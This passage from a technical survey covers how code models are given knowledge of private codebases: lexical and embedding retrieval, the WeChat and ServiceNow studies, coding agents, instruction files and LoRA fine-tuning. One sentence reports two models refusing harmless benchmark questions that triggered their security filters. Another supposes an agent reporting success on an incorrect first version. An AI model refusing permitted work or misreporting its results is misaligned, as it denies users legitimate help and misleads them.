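If names with underscores count as one word, `quote` has 15 words and `late_fee` has 10. The word `calendar` occurs in 50 of the 1,000 functions, so its IDF is ln(950.5 / 50.5) ≈ 2.94. It occurs twice in `quote`, which has exactly the average length, so it adds 2.94 · 4.4 / 3.2 ≈ 4.04 to that function's score. The contributions of the other words are calculated the same way.

| Query word | Functions that contain it | IDF | Count in `quote` | Adds to score | Count in `late_fee` | Adds to score |
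|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order` | 300 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.43 |
| `day` | 200 | 1.38 | 2 | 1.90 | 2 | 2.10 |
| `calendar` | 50 | 2.94 | 2 | 4.04 | 0 | 0 |
| `placed_at` | 20 | 3.87 | 1 | 3.87 | 0 | 0 |
| `trade_day` | 10 | 4.55 | 1 | 4.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 14.4 | | 3.5 |

The function `quote` ranks far higher because it shares the query's rare words. It also contains the call to `price_on` that the developer needs next, although that name was not in the query.

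The ranking depends entirely on shared spelling. If the developer's team had its own wrapper and the line read `day = cal.business_day(order.created)`, `quote` would match only on `day` and score 1.9, while the useless `late_fee` would still score 3.5 and rank first.

Another weakness of BM25 is that it treats every word of the unfinished code as part of the query, while the next line may depend on a single name. In *Better Call Grep*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model choose about ten exact-text searches based on the code before the cursor. In one poker program, the developer was about to call a method of `self.deck`, and a search for `Deck` found the class and examples of its use. On Python tasks that need code from another file, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produced the exact completion for 15.57% of tasks without retrieval, 24.99% with BM25 and 38.61% with its own searches.

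These exact searches failed most often on common names such as `init` or `config`, which return many irrelevant matches. In over 70% of the cases that another method solved and this one did not, the search had found the necessary code, but poor ranking or badly cut fragments kept the model from using it. Ranking the matches with BM25 and merging overlapping fragments raised the score to 42.29%.

### Embeddings and internal names

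Semantic search can match code that uses different words for the same thing. Like the retriever of Zan and colleagues, it uses an embedding model to turn each chunk and each query into a list of numbers. The system then usually ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v:

similarity(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Such a model may well notice that `business_day(order.created)` resembles `trade_day(order.placed_at)`, because the words are related in ordinary English.

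Embedding models rely heavily on names, however. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance in *CLARC*. They searched C and C++ functions from public projects using plain-language descriptions that avoided the names in the code. For 469 functions that use their project's own data types, BM25 ranked the right function first in only 9.81% of searches, compared with 71.86% for OpenAI's large embedding model and 85.93% for Voyage-code-3, a model made for code. When the names in the functions were replaced with placeholders such as `func_a`, OpenAI's model fell to 24.95% and Voyage-code-3 to 68.23%. With random names, the models scored 19.21% and 56.84%.

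An embedding model can capture the meaning of an internal name like `TradeDay` because it consists of ordinary words. If the wholesaler had called its pricing library `heron`, the model would associate the name with a bird instead of pricing. Lexical search can find `heron`, but only if the developer has already typed it.

Which method works better also depends on the query. *Practical Code RAG at Scale* (Galimzyanov, Kolomyttseva and Bogomolov, 2025) compared them at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. When the query was unfinished code, the rate of exact completions was about 10 points higher with BM25 than with the embedding model E5-large. When the query was a bug report in plain language, Voyage AI's code model ranked the files that needed fixing better than BM25 did, scoring 0.72 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, it took 19 seconds per million characters, compared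 with 0.07 for BM25.

E5-large dates from 2022, and newer embedding models seem to have caught up with BM25 on code queries. When Wu and colleagues compared BM25 with three of these newer models on public Python projects, the choice of search method changed the share of exact completions by at most 1.11 percentage points.

### 1,669 repositories at WeChat

None of these comparisons used a company's private code. Yang and colleagues searched 1,669 internal repositories at WeChat and tested code completion on 100 C++ functions from its production systems, which handle work such as remote calls, message queues and data storage. Three senior developers spent three weeks choosing the functions and marking the surrounding code and explanations to give a model. The study covers 26 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier.

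To prepare the code, the researchers traced all the header files that each C++ file depended on, including headers required by other headers. They also removed files that a tool had generated from short descriptions of message formats, and indexed the descriptions instead.

The researchers tested two kinds of retrieval. In retrieval by identifier, a large Qwen model reads the unfinished function and lists the names whose definitions would help complete it, and the system looks up those definitions. In retrieval by similarity, the system uses BM25 or one of four embedding models to retrieve up to four existing functions that resemble the unfinished one.

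Yang and colleagues did not run the generated code. They compared it with the original function using two measures from 0 to 100. Edit similarity counts the tokens that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

edit similarity = 100 · (1 − edits / length of the longer text)

CodeBLEU averages four comparisons: shared token sequences, the same sequences with important tokens weighted more heavily, code structure, and how data passes between variables.

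Neither measure shows whether a program works. If the original line is `price = pricing.price_on(item, day)` and the model writes `price = pricing.get_price(item, day)`, only one of ten tokens is wrong. The edit similarity is 90, but the program stops because `get_price` does not exist.

The table gives CodeBLEU scores for six of the models. The last column combines the results of BM25 with those of GTE-Qwen, the best of the four embedding models.

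| Model | No retrieval | Function definitions by name | BM25 | GTE-Qwen | BM25 and GTE-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 24.42 | 37.28 | 47.78 | 46.69 | 48.78 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 33.24 | 37.62 | 43.21 | 44.44 | 29.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.02 | 39.64 | 49.80 | 53.47 | 52.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38.05 | 42.23 | 55.76 | 60.79 | 63.73 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 22.50 | 11.60 | 19.17 | 16.26 | 13.72 |
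| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 35.23 | 42.24 | 55.14 | 60.28 | 63.62 |

Retrieval made a bigger difference than model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with BM25 retrieval scored well above DeepSeek-V3 without retrieval. The older CodeLlama-70B was an exception and did worse with every method.

### Why similar functions helped more than definitions

DeepSeek-V3 gained 7 points from function definitions and 25 from similar functions. A similar function shows where a call's arguments come from, as documentation examples do, and what usually happens before and after the call. Looking up names in the unfinished code may also miss functions that the code has not mentioned yet.

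The metrics probably exaggerate the difference, because a completion that copies the layout and variable names of a neighbouring function resembles the original more closely whether or not it works. In *Better Call Grep*, the model chose its own searches, which also used exact names and clearly beat BM25. But those searches returned uses of a name along with its definition, and the model had to complete short pieces of code, where a single name can determine whether the answer is right. Companies therefore have little reason to rule out search by name, particularly if it also returns existing callers.

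### Combining lexical and semantic search

Yang and colleagues conclude that lexical search works well with models of all sizes, whereas semantic search helps larger models more. The evidence for lexical search is strong, because BM25, a lexical method, raised the CodeBLEU score of every model except CodeLlama-70B. BM25 also needs no training on the company's code.

Model size has a less regular effect on semantic search. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, GTE-Qwen's lead over BM25 grew from 3.5 points with the 3-billion-parameter model to about 5 points with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. But GTE-Qwen was slightly behind BM25 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and with DeepSeek-V2.5, one of the largest models in the study. The choice of embedding model mattered more. CodeBERT, an older model that was not built for search, raised DeepSeek-V3's score by only 3 points.

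BM25 and GTE-Qwen also found different code, with no result in common for 64 of the 100 test functions. Combining them added about 3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B compared with GTE-Qwen alone. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters gained little or did worse, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B lost almost 15 points. A small model may not be able to tell which of several different examples to follow, so a company using one should test the combination first.

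Three WeChat developers who were not authors of the study rated completions that three of the larger models wrote for 52 of the functions. They preferred the combination for all three models, choosing it in about half of the individual comparisons. Missing or wrong logic accounted for around 52% of the errors they marked. Retrieval can supply an existing function's name and an example of its use, but the model still has to work out what the new function should do.

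BM25 would have found better examples with a better query. When the researchers searched with the complete function, including the part the model had to write, BM25 raised DeepSeek-V3's score to 63.63 instead of 55.14. A real system does not have the finished function, but it can search with a model's draft of the missing part. Another option is to train a model on the company's code. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026), this worked better than retrieval with the same information.

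### Predicting an unnamed function at ServiceNow

Developers on ServiceNow's platform keep reusable JavaScript code in components called Script Includes. In *DeepCodeSeek*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2025) describe a system that predicts which of these components a piece of unfinished code needs. They built 850 test cases from real ServiceNow code and removed the needed component's name from everything before the cursor. Without retrieval, a language model named the right component in only 5% of cases.

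In one case, the developer has written two nested loops that compare two lists of users and copy the matches to a third. The platform already has a component for this, `ArrayUtil`, but the code doesn't contain that name. The developer could find the component by searching for its name, but would have to know to search for it.

DeepCodeSeek's index covers 277 components with 3,337 functions. Before searching, the system narrows the candidates using the platform's records of where each component belongs, which cuts the search space by about 59%. The index contains structured summaries written by a language model, not the source code. Each summary describes a component's internal functions in ordinary words and gives examples of their use, so an embedding model can match it to a query even when a function's name is uninformative.

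The researchers compared three queries for the embedding search: the code before the cursor, a plain-language description of what the developer seems to want, and the code plus a model's draft of the next lines. The table shows the percentage of searches that returned the right component among the first 5, 20 or 40 results.

| Method | First 5 | First 20 | First 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.69 | 40.28 | 53.02 |
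| Existing code | 58.21 | 75.36 | 85.36 |
| Description | 63.35 | 76.87 | 82.92 |
| Code with a draft | 63.93 | 81.43 | 87.86 |

The draft gave the best results throughout. In the `ArrayUtil` case, both code queries ranked the right component first. The description, which was about identifying users common to two groups, ranked `ArrayUtil` second, behind a component for handling database records. The description was accurate, but it mentioned users instead of the arrays that contained them.

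Esakkiraja and colleagues say that their method more than doubles BM25's accuracy, which is true for the first 5 results but not for the first 40. Much of the lead comes from the summaries. An embedding search over the original index found the right component among the first 40 results in 54.12% of cases, about as often as BM25. With the new index, it did so in 85.36% of cases. The study does not show how much BM25 would gain from the same summaries.

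The code just before the call was the most useful part of the query. Searching with the last eight to ten lines worked slightly better than searching with more, and removing the final one or two lines reduced accuracy considerably.

These figures cover only the 705 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the developer's intention to be clear. The main results exclude the other 145, so accuracy on everyday code would probably be lower.

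### A small reranker that beat a larger one

Forty results are a lot to put in a prompt when only one is needed, so DeepCodeSeek uses a second model, a reranker, to move the best candidates to the top. For each candidate, the reranker reads the code and the component's summary together and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the component would help. This is more precise than comparing two lists of numbers but slower, because the reranker has to read every candidate for each new query.

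A standard Qwen reranker with 8 billion parameters placed the right component in the top five in 66.10% of cases, compared with 61.84% for the version with 0.6 billion parameters. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained the smaller model on public JavaScript and TypeScript code, which raised its score to 63.26%. They then used reinforcement learning, adding one point for each correct "yes" or "no" and subtracting one for each wrong answer. This raised the score to 68.58%, and the small model took about 40% as long as the large one.

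The reinforcement learning used only 204 examples, which Claude 3.7 wrote for components that appeared in neither the earlier training data nor the tests. Training on these examples alone did not work because the model quickly overfit.

The small model's lead of 2.5 points is modest, at about 17 test cases. The 8-billion-parameter model had received no ServiceNow training and might have improved with it. The result is still useful because a small amount of specialised training allowed the small model to replace one thirteen times its size. General ability also helps: in a separate comparison of rerankers, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 72.60%, against 65.84% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

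DeepCodeSeek's tests measure only retrieval, not how often a model then writes correct code. Models can misuse a function even when its exact documentation is in the prompt.

### When the search finds too little

A search normally returns its best matches even if none of them is useful. One safeguard is to ignore results with low scores. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tested this rule on a lexical search. The rule correctly rejected the results in all 32 cases where the query belonged to a completely different project, but in only 17 of 50 realistic cases, where the query fitted the project but the project contained no useful code. The results in these 50 cases share many words with the query, so their scores look normal.

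A system in *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) can filter out functions that the search returned by mistake, but it cannot identify a necessary function that the search missed. A coding agent can detect the missing function when its program fails and search again, while a simple completion tool gets only one attempt.

Ravuri (2026), in *RCL*, proposes a retrieval-confidence layer, a check between the search and the model that estimates whether something is missing. It first analyses the codebase to list the internal functions and types that the new code is likely to need. Coverage is the share of this list that appears in the search results. For each missing item, the layer also estimates novelty, from 0 for something the model probably knows from public code to 1 for something it has almost certainly never seen. The estimate uses the rarity of the name in public code, signs of internal naming,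 and a language model's own judgement of how familiar the item looks. The two parts combine as follows:

confidence = coverage · (1 − average novelty of the missing items)

If the confidence is below a threshold, the system searches for the missing items. If the confidence is still too low after a few rounds, the model writes the code anyway, and the system marks it for human review.

Suppose a new function at the wholesaler needs ten internal items, and the search finds all except `price_on`, with a novelty of 0.9. The confidence is 0.9 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.09, so the system rightly searches again.

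A flaw in the formula is that confidence can rise when the search finds less. If the search also misses a `format_date` function with a novelty of 0.1, coverage falls to 0.8, but the average novelty of the missing items falls to 0.5, so confidence rises to 0.8 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. Adding up the novelty of the missing items instead of averaging it would avoid this.

The list of necessary items is also hard to draw up before the code exists. Calls and imports near the cursor provide clues, but the list may omit a function that nobody has called there yet. The layer could then report full coverage while the most important function is missing. The score also doesn't account for unwritten conventions, such as pricing orders according to when the customer placed them.

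Ravuri proposes a benchmark that would imitate private code by renaming some common functions in open-source Java projects and adding invented internal functions and conventions. Every task would depend on at least one of these additions, and automatic tests would check the generated code. This would extend the renaming method used for MonkeyEval to whole projects, including conventions.

So far, Ravuri has published results only from a much smaller trial, with nine queries on an artificial codebase of 16 functions. With ordinary retrieval, the code that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote used an average of 79.8% of the required internal functions and made ten calls to functions that did not exist. With the confidence layer, it used 84.1% and made seven such calls. When more code was retrieved for every query instead, it used 82.5% and again made ten such calls.

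The layer triggered an additional search for only three of the nine queries. On those three, invented calls fell from seven to three. On the other six, the model received the same prompt with and without the layer, yet it invented three functions without the layer and four with it. Chance alone can therefore change the count, and three queries are too few to measure the layer's effect. The trial also compared only function names and did not compile or run the programs.

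## Coding agents that search the repository and read written guidance

A coding agent can use the results of one search to think of a better name to search for next. It often searches the source files directly with ordinary commands, without the prepared indexes that WeChat and ServiceNow used. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) recorded how four agents worked on little-known Python projects, counting each command or edit as one step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 41 steps per task and GPT-5.2 about 12.

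### From the first search to a passing test

Suppose a developer at the wholesaler asks an agent for a monthly statement that lists a customer's orders with their prices. The agent has never seen the codebase, so it starts by looking around:

```
grep -rn "price" --include="*.py" .
cat pricing/lookup.py
grep -rn "price_on(" .
cat reports/daily_sales.py
```

The first command finds every line that contains the word "price". There are several hundred, and many mention a library called `pricing`. The agent opens the library, finds `price_on` and sees that it needs a `TradeDay`. The third command lists the places that call `price_on`. The agent opens the one closest to its own task, a sales report for the home market, and copies the pattern:

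```python
calendar = load_calendar("home")
for order in orders:
    day = calendar.trade_day(order.placed_at)
    price = pricing.price_on(order.item, day)
```

The agent then runs the project's tests. One test prices a foreign order from a day when the head office was closed, and the new code fails it. The agent reads two more callers, sees that both write `load_calendar(order.market)`, changes the line to match, and reruns the tests, which now pass.

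The definition gave the agent the function's name and signature, and the callers showed where a trading day comes from. The agent also followed a convention without recognising it, because the line it copied happens to use the time of the order. If it had started from a stock report that values goods at today's price, it would probably have copied the current time. Without that foreign order in the test suite, the agent would have stopped at its incorrect first version and reported success.

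Suppose the statement is slow, and the developer asks the agent to speed it up. The agent saves each price in its order, and all tests pass. The company had already rejected this idea, but no file contains the reason, and no error prompts the agent to look for one. The commit history and old pull requests, where colleagues discuss proposed changes before accepting them, sometimes help. On an InfoQ podcast about LinkedIn's agents, the advice was to supply this kind of history.

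### Questions about a codebase

An agent can pass tests with a poor understanding of the surrounding code. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measures that understanding directly. In its Codebase QnA part, agents must run the software to answer questions that a developer might ask while getting to know a project.

The 124 questions are about 11 well-known public projects that Scale AI took from SWE-Bench Pro, so the scores do not measure work on private code. About a third of the questions are about a system's design and 30% are about the causes of strange behaviour. In one of the latter, a user of the load-testing tool k6 sees connection times of exactly zero and suspects a bug. The agent has to work out that the times are zero because later requests reuse an open connection. It also has to explain four other oddities, none of which is the fault the user suspects.

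Experts wrote an average of 12.3 criteria for each question, each a single fact that a correct answer must contain. Claude Opus 4.5 checks the answer against each criterion, and the agent passes only if its answer meets them all. An agent that changes the project's source code fails. The table gives selected pass rates, in percent, from Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard in October 2026.

| Model | Harness | Pass rate |
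|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.17 ± 5.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 59.95 ± 4.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.14 ± 4.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.26 ± 4.93 |
| GLM 5.2 | mini-swe-agent | 48.12 ± 5.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 45.43 ± 5.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 40.32 ± 5.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.30 ± 5.00 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the top four models, but the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is far larger than any of them. The scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol understate what these models can do, because both refused some harmless questions that triggered their security filters, and Scale counted the refusals as failures.

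Opus 5 resolved nearly all the tasks in the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. Much of the difference is due to the strict marking. If an agent met each criterion independently with probability q, it would pass a question with 12.3 criteria with probability q to the power of 12.3. A pass rate of 63.17% then requires

q = 0.6317^(1/12.3) ≈ 0.963.

Opus 5 may therefore get about 96% of the individual facts right, or somewhat fewer if its mistakes cluster in the hardest questions. Such an answer is useful but risky for a new employee who doesn't know the codebase and so can't tell which fact is wrong.

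More searching seems to help. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 performed more than twice as many searches, file operations and program runs as Opus 4.6, and scored 36.3% compared with 30.0%. Scale Labs also found that longer answers passed more often, as expected when an answer fails for missing any required fact.

### LinkedIn's playbooks

LinkedIn engineers write down internal procedures in a form that an agent can carry out. *Context Engineering at LinkedIn* (Prakash, 2026) describes the system, Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools (CAPT). By June 2026, employees had contributed more than 500 of these procedures, which LinkedIn calls playbooks or skills.

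According to ZenML's *Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools* (2026), a summary of LinkedIn's own account, a playbook contains its purpose, required inputs, relevant files and a series of instructions. One playbook covers cleanup after an A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. When the test ends, somebody has to remove the code for the losing version, which only a few specialists at LinkedIn knew how to do safely. The playbook combines their instructions with code search and access to the test management system, so an engineer from any team can have an agent do the work.

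Playbooks reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Each playbook appears to the agent as a tool that it can call, next to tools for reading logs or querying databases. Most agents work best with a few dozen tools, however, and LinkedIn has hundreds. CAPT therefore shows the agent only a small set of general tools:

1. `get_tools_for_tags` returns the tools for a subject, such as "experimentation".
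2. `get_tool_info` returns the description and inputs of one of them.
3. `exec_tool` runs it.

This adds a few seconds to a task but keeps hundreds of irrelevant descriptions out of the context. Platform teams maintain company-wide playbooks, while other teams keep their own in their repositories. At the wholesaler, the pricing team could store next to the `pricing` library a playbook for adding a market.

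Prakash reports a 20% productivity gain with no loss of reliability, and more than 600 automated workflows. The published description of the talk does not define productivity or name a period or comparison group. LinkedIn says that sorting and investigating a new customer issue takes about 70% less time in many areas, and that teams report getting from a question to a usable data analysis three times as fast. ZenML notes that these numbers seem to come from particular uses, not from controlled experiments. CAPT logs every call, including the repository and whether the call succeeded. These logs can show how often engineers use a playbook, but not how long the same work would have taken without it.

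Much of the reported benefit also comes from giving agents access to logs, past incidents and data, so even a carefully measured 20% would not show how much playbooks improve code that uses internal libraries.

### Netflix's decision records

A Netflix team that maintains the software behind sign-up and billing wrote 45 architecture decision records for people and agents to read, according to InfoQ's *Netflix at QConSF 2026* (2026). Each record is a short document that explains one technical decision and the reasons for it.

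The team started after a disappointing trial, which Le Fil IA's *Netflix à QConSF 2026* (2026) describes from a talk by Mark Khuzam, one of the team's engineers. An agent needed four attempts to convert a set of tests, and each time the engineers had to add instructions, such as which functions to use and how to simulate data. The documentation was so hard to search that the agent filled its context before reaching the right page. The existing tests were no better as a guide, because they were written differently in different parts of the codebase.

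Each record has five parts: context, decision, pattern to follow, pattern to avoid and instructions for AI. The wholesaler could use the same format for the decision that its agent overlooked:

```
Context:  Customers pay the price at the time of the order.
          Accounting recalculates every invoice from the library.
Decision: Do not save prices in orders.
Follow:   pricing.price_on(item, day), with day from order.placed_at
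Avoid:    order.saved_price
For AI:   If lookups are slow, cache them within a single run only.
```

An agent that reads this before speeding up the monthly statement has both the rule and an acceptable alternative. An agent can use the reason a system works as it does as soon as a colleague has recorded it. *How Context Mastery Creates the New 10x Engineer*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, is more pessimistic and describes knowing how and why systems evolved as something that "remains uniquely human", which is true only of knowledge that nobody has written down.

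Netflix uses the records at several points, according to the abstract of Khuzam's talk at QCon San Francisco (2026). They go into every agent session before the agent writes code, and the team checks the agent's plan against them. A review agent then compares the finished change with the same records. The first version of this agent left 23 comments on a single pull request, starting with general praise. It now reports only confirmed problems that should block the change, each with evidence, a correction and the rule the change breaks.

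Le Fil IA reports that pull requests rose by 32% in a year and that developers' rating of the internal framework (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics) rose from -3 to +25. The records were only one of several changes. The team also chose one standard pattern for each common task and moved old code to it, which would make a codebase easier for agents to work with even without records. Coding agents themselves improved a great deal over the same year. The rise in pull requests may also mean that the team now splits its work into smaller pieces.

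### METR's studies of developer speed

Reports of time saved need particular care, because developers can misjudge it badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, a research non-profit that measures AI abilities. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

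Becker and colleagues listed unwritten knowledge among the likely causes. The developers knew a great deal about their projects that was not written down, and the models did not have that knowledge. The trial could not separate this from other causes, such as the size of the projects or how fast the developers already worked without help.

METR published a follow-up in February 2026 that, unlike the original trial, suggested AI saved developers time. With newer tools, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The ranges ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so neither result ruled out no effect. Many participants had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed some of the tasks on which AI helps most.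 METR therefore considered the estimates unreliable and began to redesign the study.

Current agents are far more capable than the models in METR's early-2025 trial, so the slowdown in that trial is a poor guide to how they perform. Still, what developers believed in the trial differed from what METR measured, which is a good reason to be cautious about LinkedIn's figures, since some of them come from teams' own reports.

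### Controlled tests of instruction files

The most common way to give an agent written guidance is a file in the repository's main folder, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The agent's software loads it at the start of a session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that a typical project's instructions are 818 words long and that 98.2% of projects include at least one rule. The most common rules covered code conventions (74.4% of projects), followed by building the software (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%).

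Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had added such a file. Each agent attempted each task once with no file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file that an agent had written using its maker's recommended command. The researchers also tested agent-written files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on popular projects that have no instruction files.

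Machine-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 2% on the little-known projects and 0.5% on the popular ones. Human-written files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the human-written files did significantly better than the machine-written ones. The files had a clearer effect on cost. The table shows the average number of steps and the cost in dollars per task on the little-known projects.

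| Model | No file | Machine-written file | Human-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 steps, $1.15 | 46.5 steps, $1.33 | 45.3 steps, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 steps, $0.38 | 13.1 steps, $0.57 | 13.6 steps, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 40.6 steps, $0.18 | 46.9 steps, $0.20 | 46.6 steps, $0.19 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 31.5 steps, $0.13 | 34.2 steps, $0.15 | 32.8 steps, $0.15 |

Averaged over the four models, machine-written files raised the cost by 23% and human-written ones by 19%.

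*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), published a month earlier, found instead that agents worked faster and generated less text when the project's file was present. The median time per task fell from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the average amount of generated text fell by about 20%. These numbers don't measure whether the agents' changes were correct. Most of the reduction in text came from a few runs that had generated very large amounts, so the files may have kept the agent from getting badly lost. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so both results may be right for their own conditions.

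Success rates followed the same pattern with newer models. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on tasks from three public Python projects. The agents attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: without guidance, with the full `AGENTS.md` file in the prompt, and with a set of documents they could open when needed. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed all the tests.

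| Guidance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Full `AGENTS.md` in the prompt | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Documents to open when needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Khatri calculates that it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. It would have needed 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

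Khatri also read the attempts that failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one, the agent wrote an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug that no instruction file would have prevented. Another case is less clear. A task in Google's Firebase library required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request had failed. Khatri calls this a poor design choice. It could also be a missing convention, since one sentence from a maintainer would have settled the matter, and the existing instruction file evidently lacked it.

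### Which instructions make a difference

Agents in these experiments generally followed the instruction files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. They used a project's own tools 2.5 times per task when a file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. Agents can therefore learn from an instruction file to use commands that they would otherwise rarely use.

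The file for opshin, one of the projects in Khatri's study, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67 without it, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The warning plausibly explains the saving, because a test's source code doesn't show how long the full suite will run. However, the result comes from only five tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no such saving.

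Descriptions of the codebase were much less useful. Gloaguen and colleagues found a section describing the project's structure in eight of the 12 human-written files they studied, and in nearly all the files written by three of the four models. None of the agents found the relevant source files meaningfully sooner with such a file. An agent can list folders and search for names by itself, so an overview mostly repeats what it would discover within a few steps.

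Instruction files can also add work. Agents that had them ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 generated about 20% more reasoning text with human-written files than without them. Thorough testing is a sensible rule, but it wastes effort on tasks the agent would have solved anyway. GPT-5.1 mini sometimes ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it repeatedly, although the whole text was already in its context.

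*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether each permanent instruction improves results enough to justify keeping it. At the wholesaler, an instruction that prices depend on the order's own market would probably pass, because using the wrong market is an easy and expensive mistake, while a description of the `reports` folder probably wouldn't. LinkedIn's design avoids part of the problem because an agent opens a playbook only for a task that needs it.

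Both controlled experiments counted only whether the tests passed, so they were a weak test of rules about conventions. For the 138 tasks, an AI agent wrote a detailed description of the required behaviour, and the tests were meant to accept any program that fitted it. An agent could therefore ignore the project's house style and still pass. Conventions are the most common subject of instruction files, so much of the files' possible benefit went unmeasured. The projects were also in Python, whose usual tools every model can use well. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with less common languages, and the same argument applies to a company's internal tools.

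### Finding conventions and keeping them current

Many useful rules never reach a file because developers follow them without thinking. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that looks for such rules before an agent starts work. It collects what the project's documents and settings state, and it also proposes unwritten rules from patterns in the code. For each proposal, it checks how far a defined group of files really follows the pattern. It records a rule in four parts:

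n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the required behaviour, s is the set of files it covers, c is the condition under which it applies, and e is any exception. For the wholesaler, r could be "use the time of the order", s all files that call `price_on`, and c "when the program prices an existing order". An exception might cover quotations for orders that nobody has placed yet. Without the condition, a rule such as "always use `placed_at`" would make an agent look for an order time in code that has no order.

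If RepoNorm finds that 19 of 20 callers follow the rule, the other may be a legitimate exception or an old bug. Only someone who knows the business can tell which.

Written rules also go out of date, because nothing normally connects the text to the code it describes. A developer who renames `price_on` can easily leave the old name in `AGENTS.md`. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) proposes storing each rule with a link to the relevant lines of code and a fingerprint of their content, so that software can flag the rule when those lines change. According to the same paper, an up-to-date rule in a plain text file can work as well as a more elaborate system, at least for telling an agent which command checks its work.

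Netflix has a separate agent update the documentation after each accepted change. Its tool for questions that span several services cites a specific code version, file and line number in every answer, because shared copies of the code kept going out of date.

An outdated convention is harder to notice than an outdated function name. Suppose the guidance still contained an instruction, written before the wholesaler's dispute with its large customer, to price orders by their delivery date. Agents would probably follow it, and `price_on` would return a valid price for the wrong day.

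## Fine-tuning a small model on one library or repository

In every session, written guidance and retrieved code take up context, and the model has to infer how to apply them. Fine-tuning moves some of that knowledge into the model's weights. This requires access to the weights, so researchers have mostly tested it on small open models, which a company can also run on its own machines.

### What LoRA trains

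Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it takes a lot of memory, and each fine-tuned version is a complete copy of the model. A copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights belong to large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

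W = W₀ + B · A

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same size as W₀, but training adjusts only

4,096 · 16 + 16 · 4,096 = 131,072

numbers, 128 times fewer. In return, the correction is less flexible, because each of its rows has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. Hu and colleagues expected this to be enough for adapting a trained model to a new task. In their tests on language tasks, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

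B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before when training begins. After training, a company can add the correction to W₀ permanently, which leaves the model as fast as it was, or store it separately as an adapter and load it when needed. One adapter for GPT-3 took up only 35 megabytes. The wholesaler could keep one adapter for its pricing code and another for its accounting code.

### Why a model writes poor exercises for an unknown library

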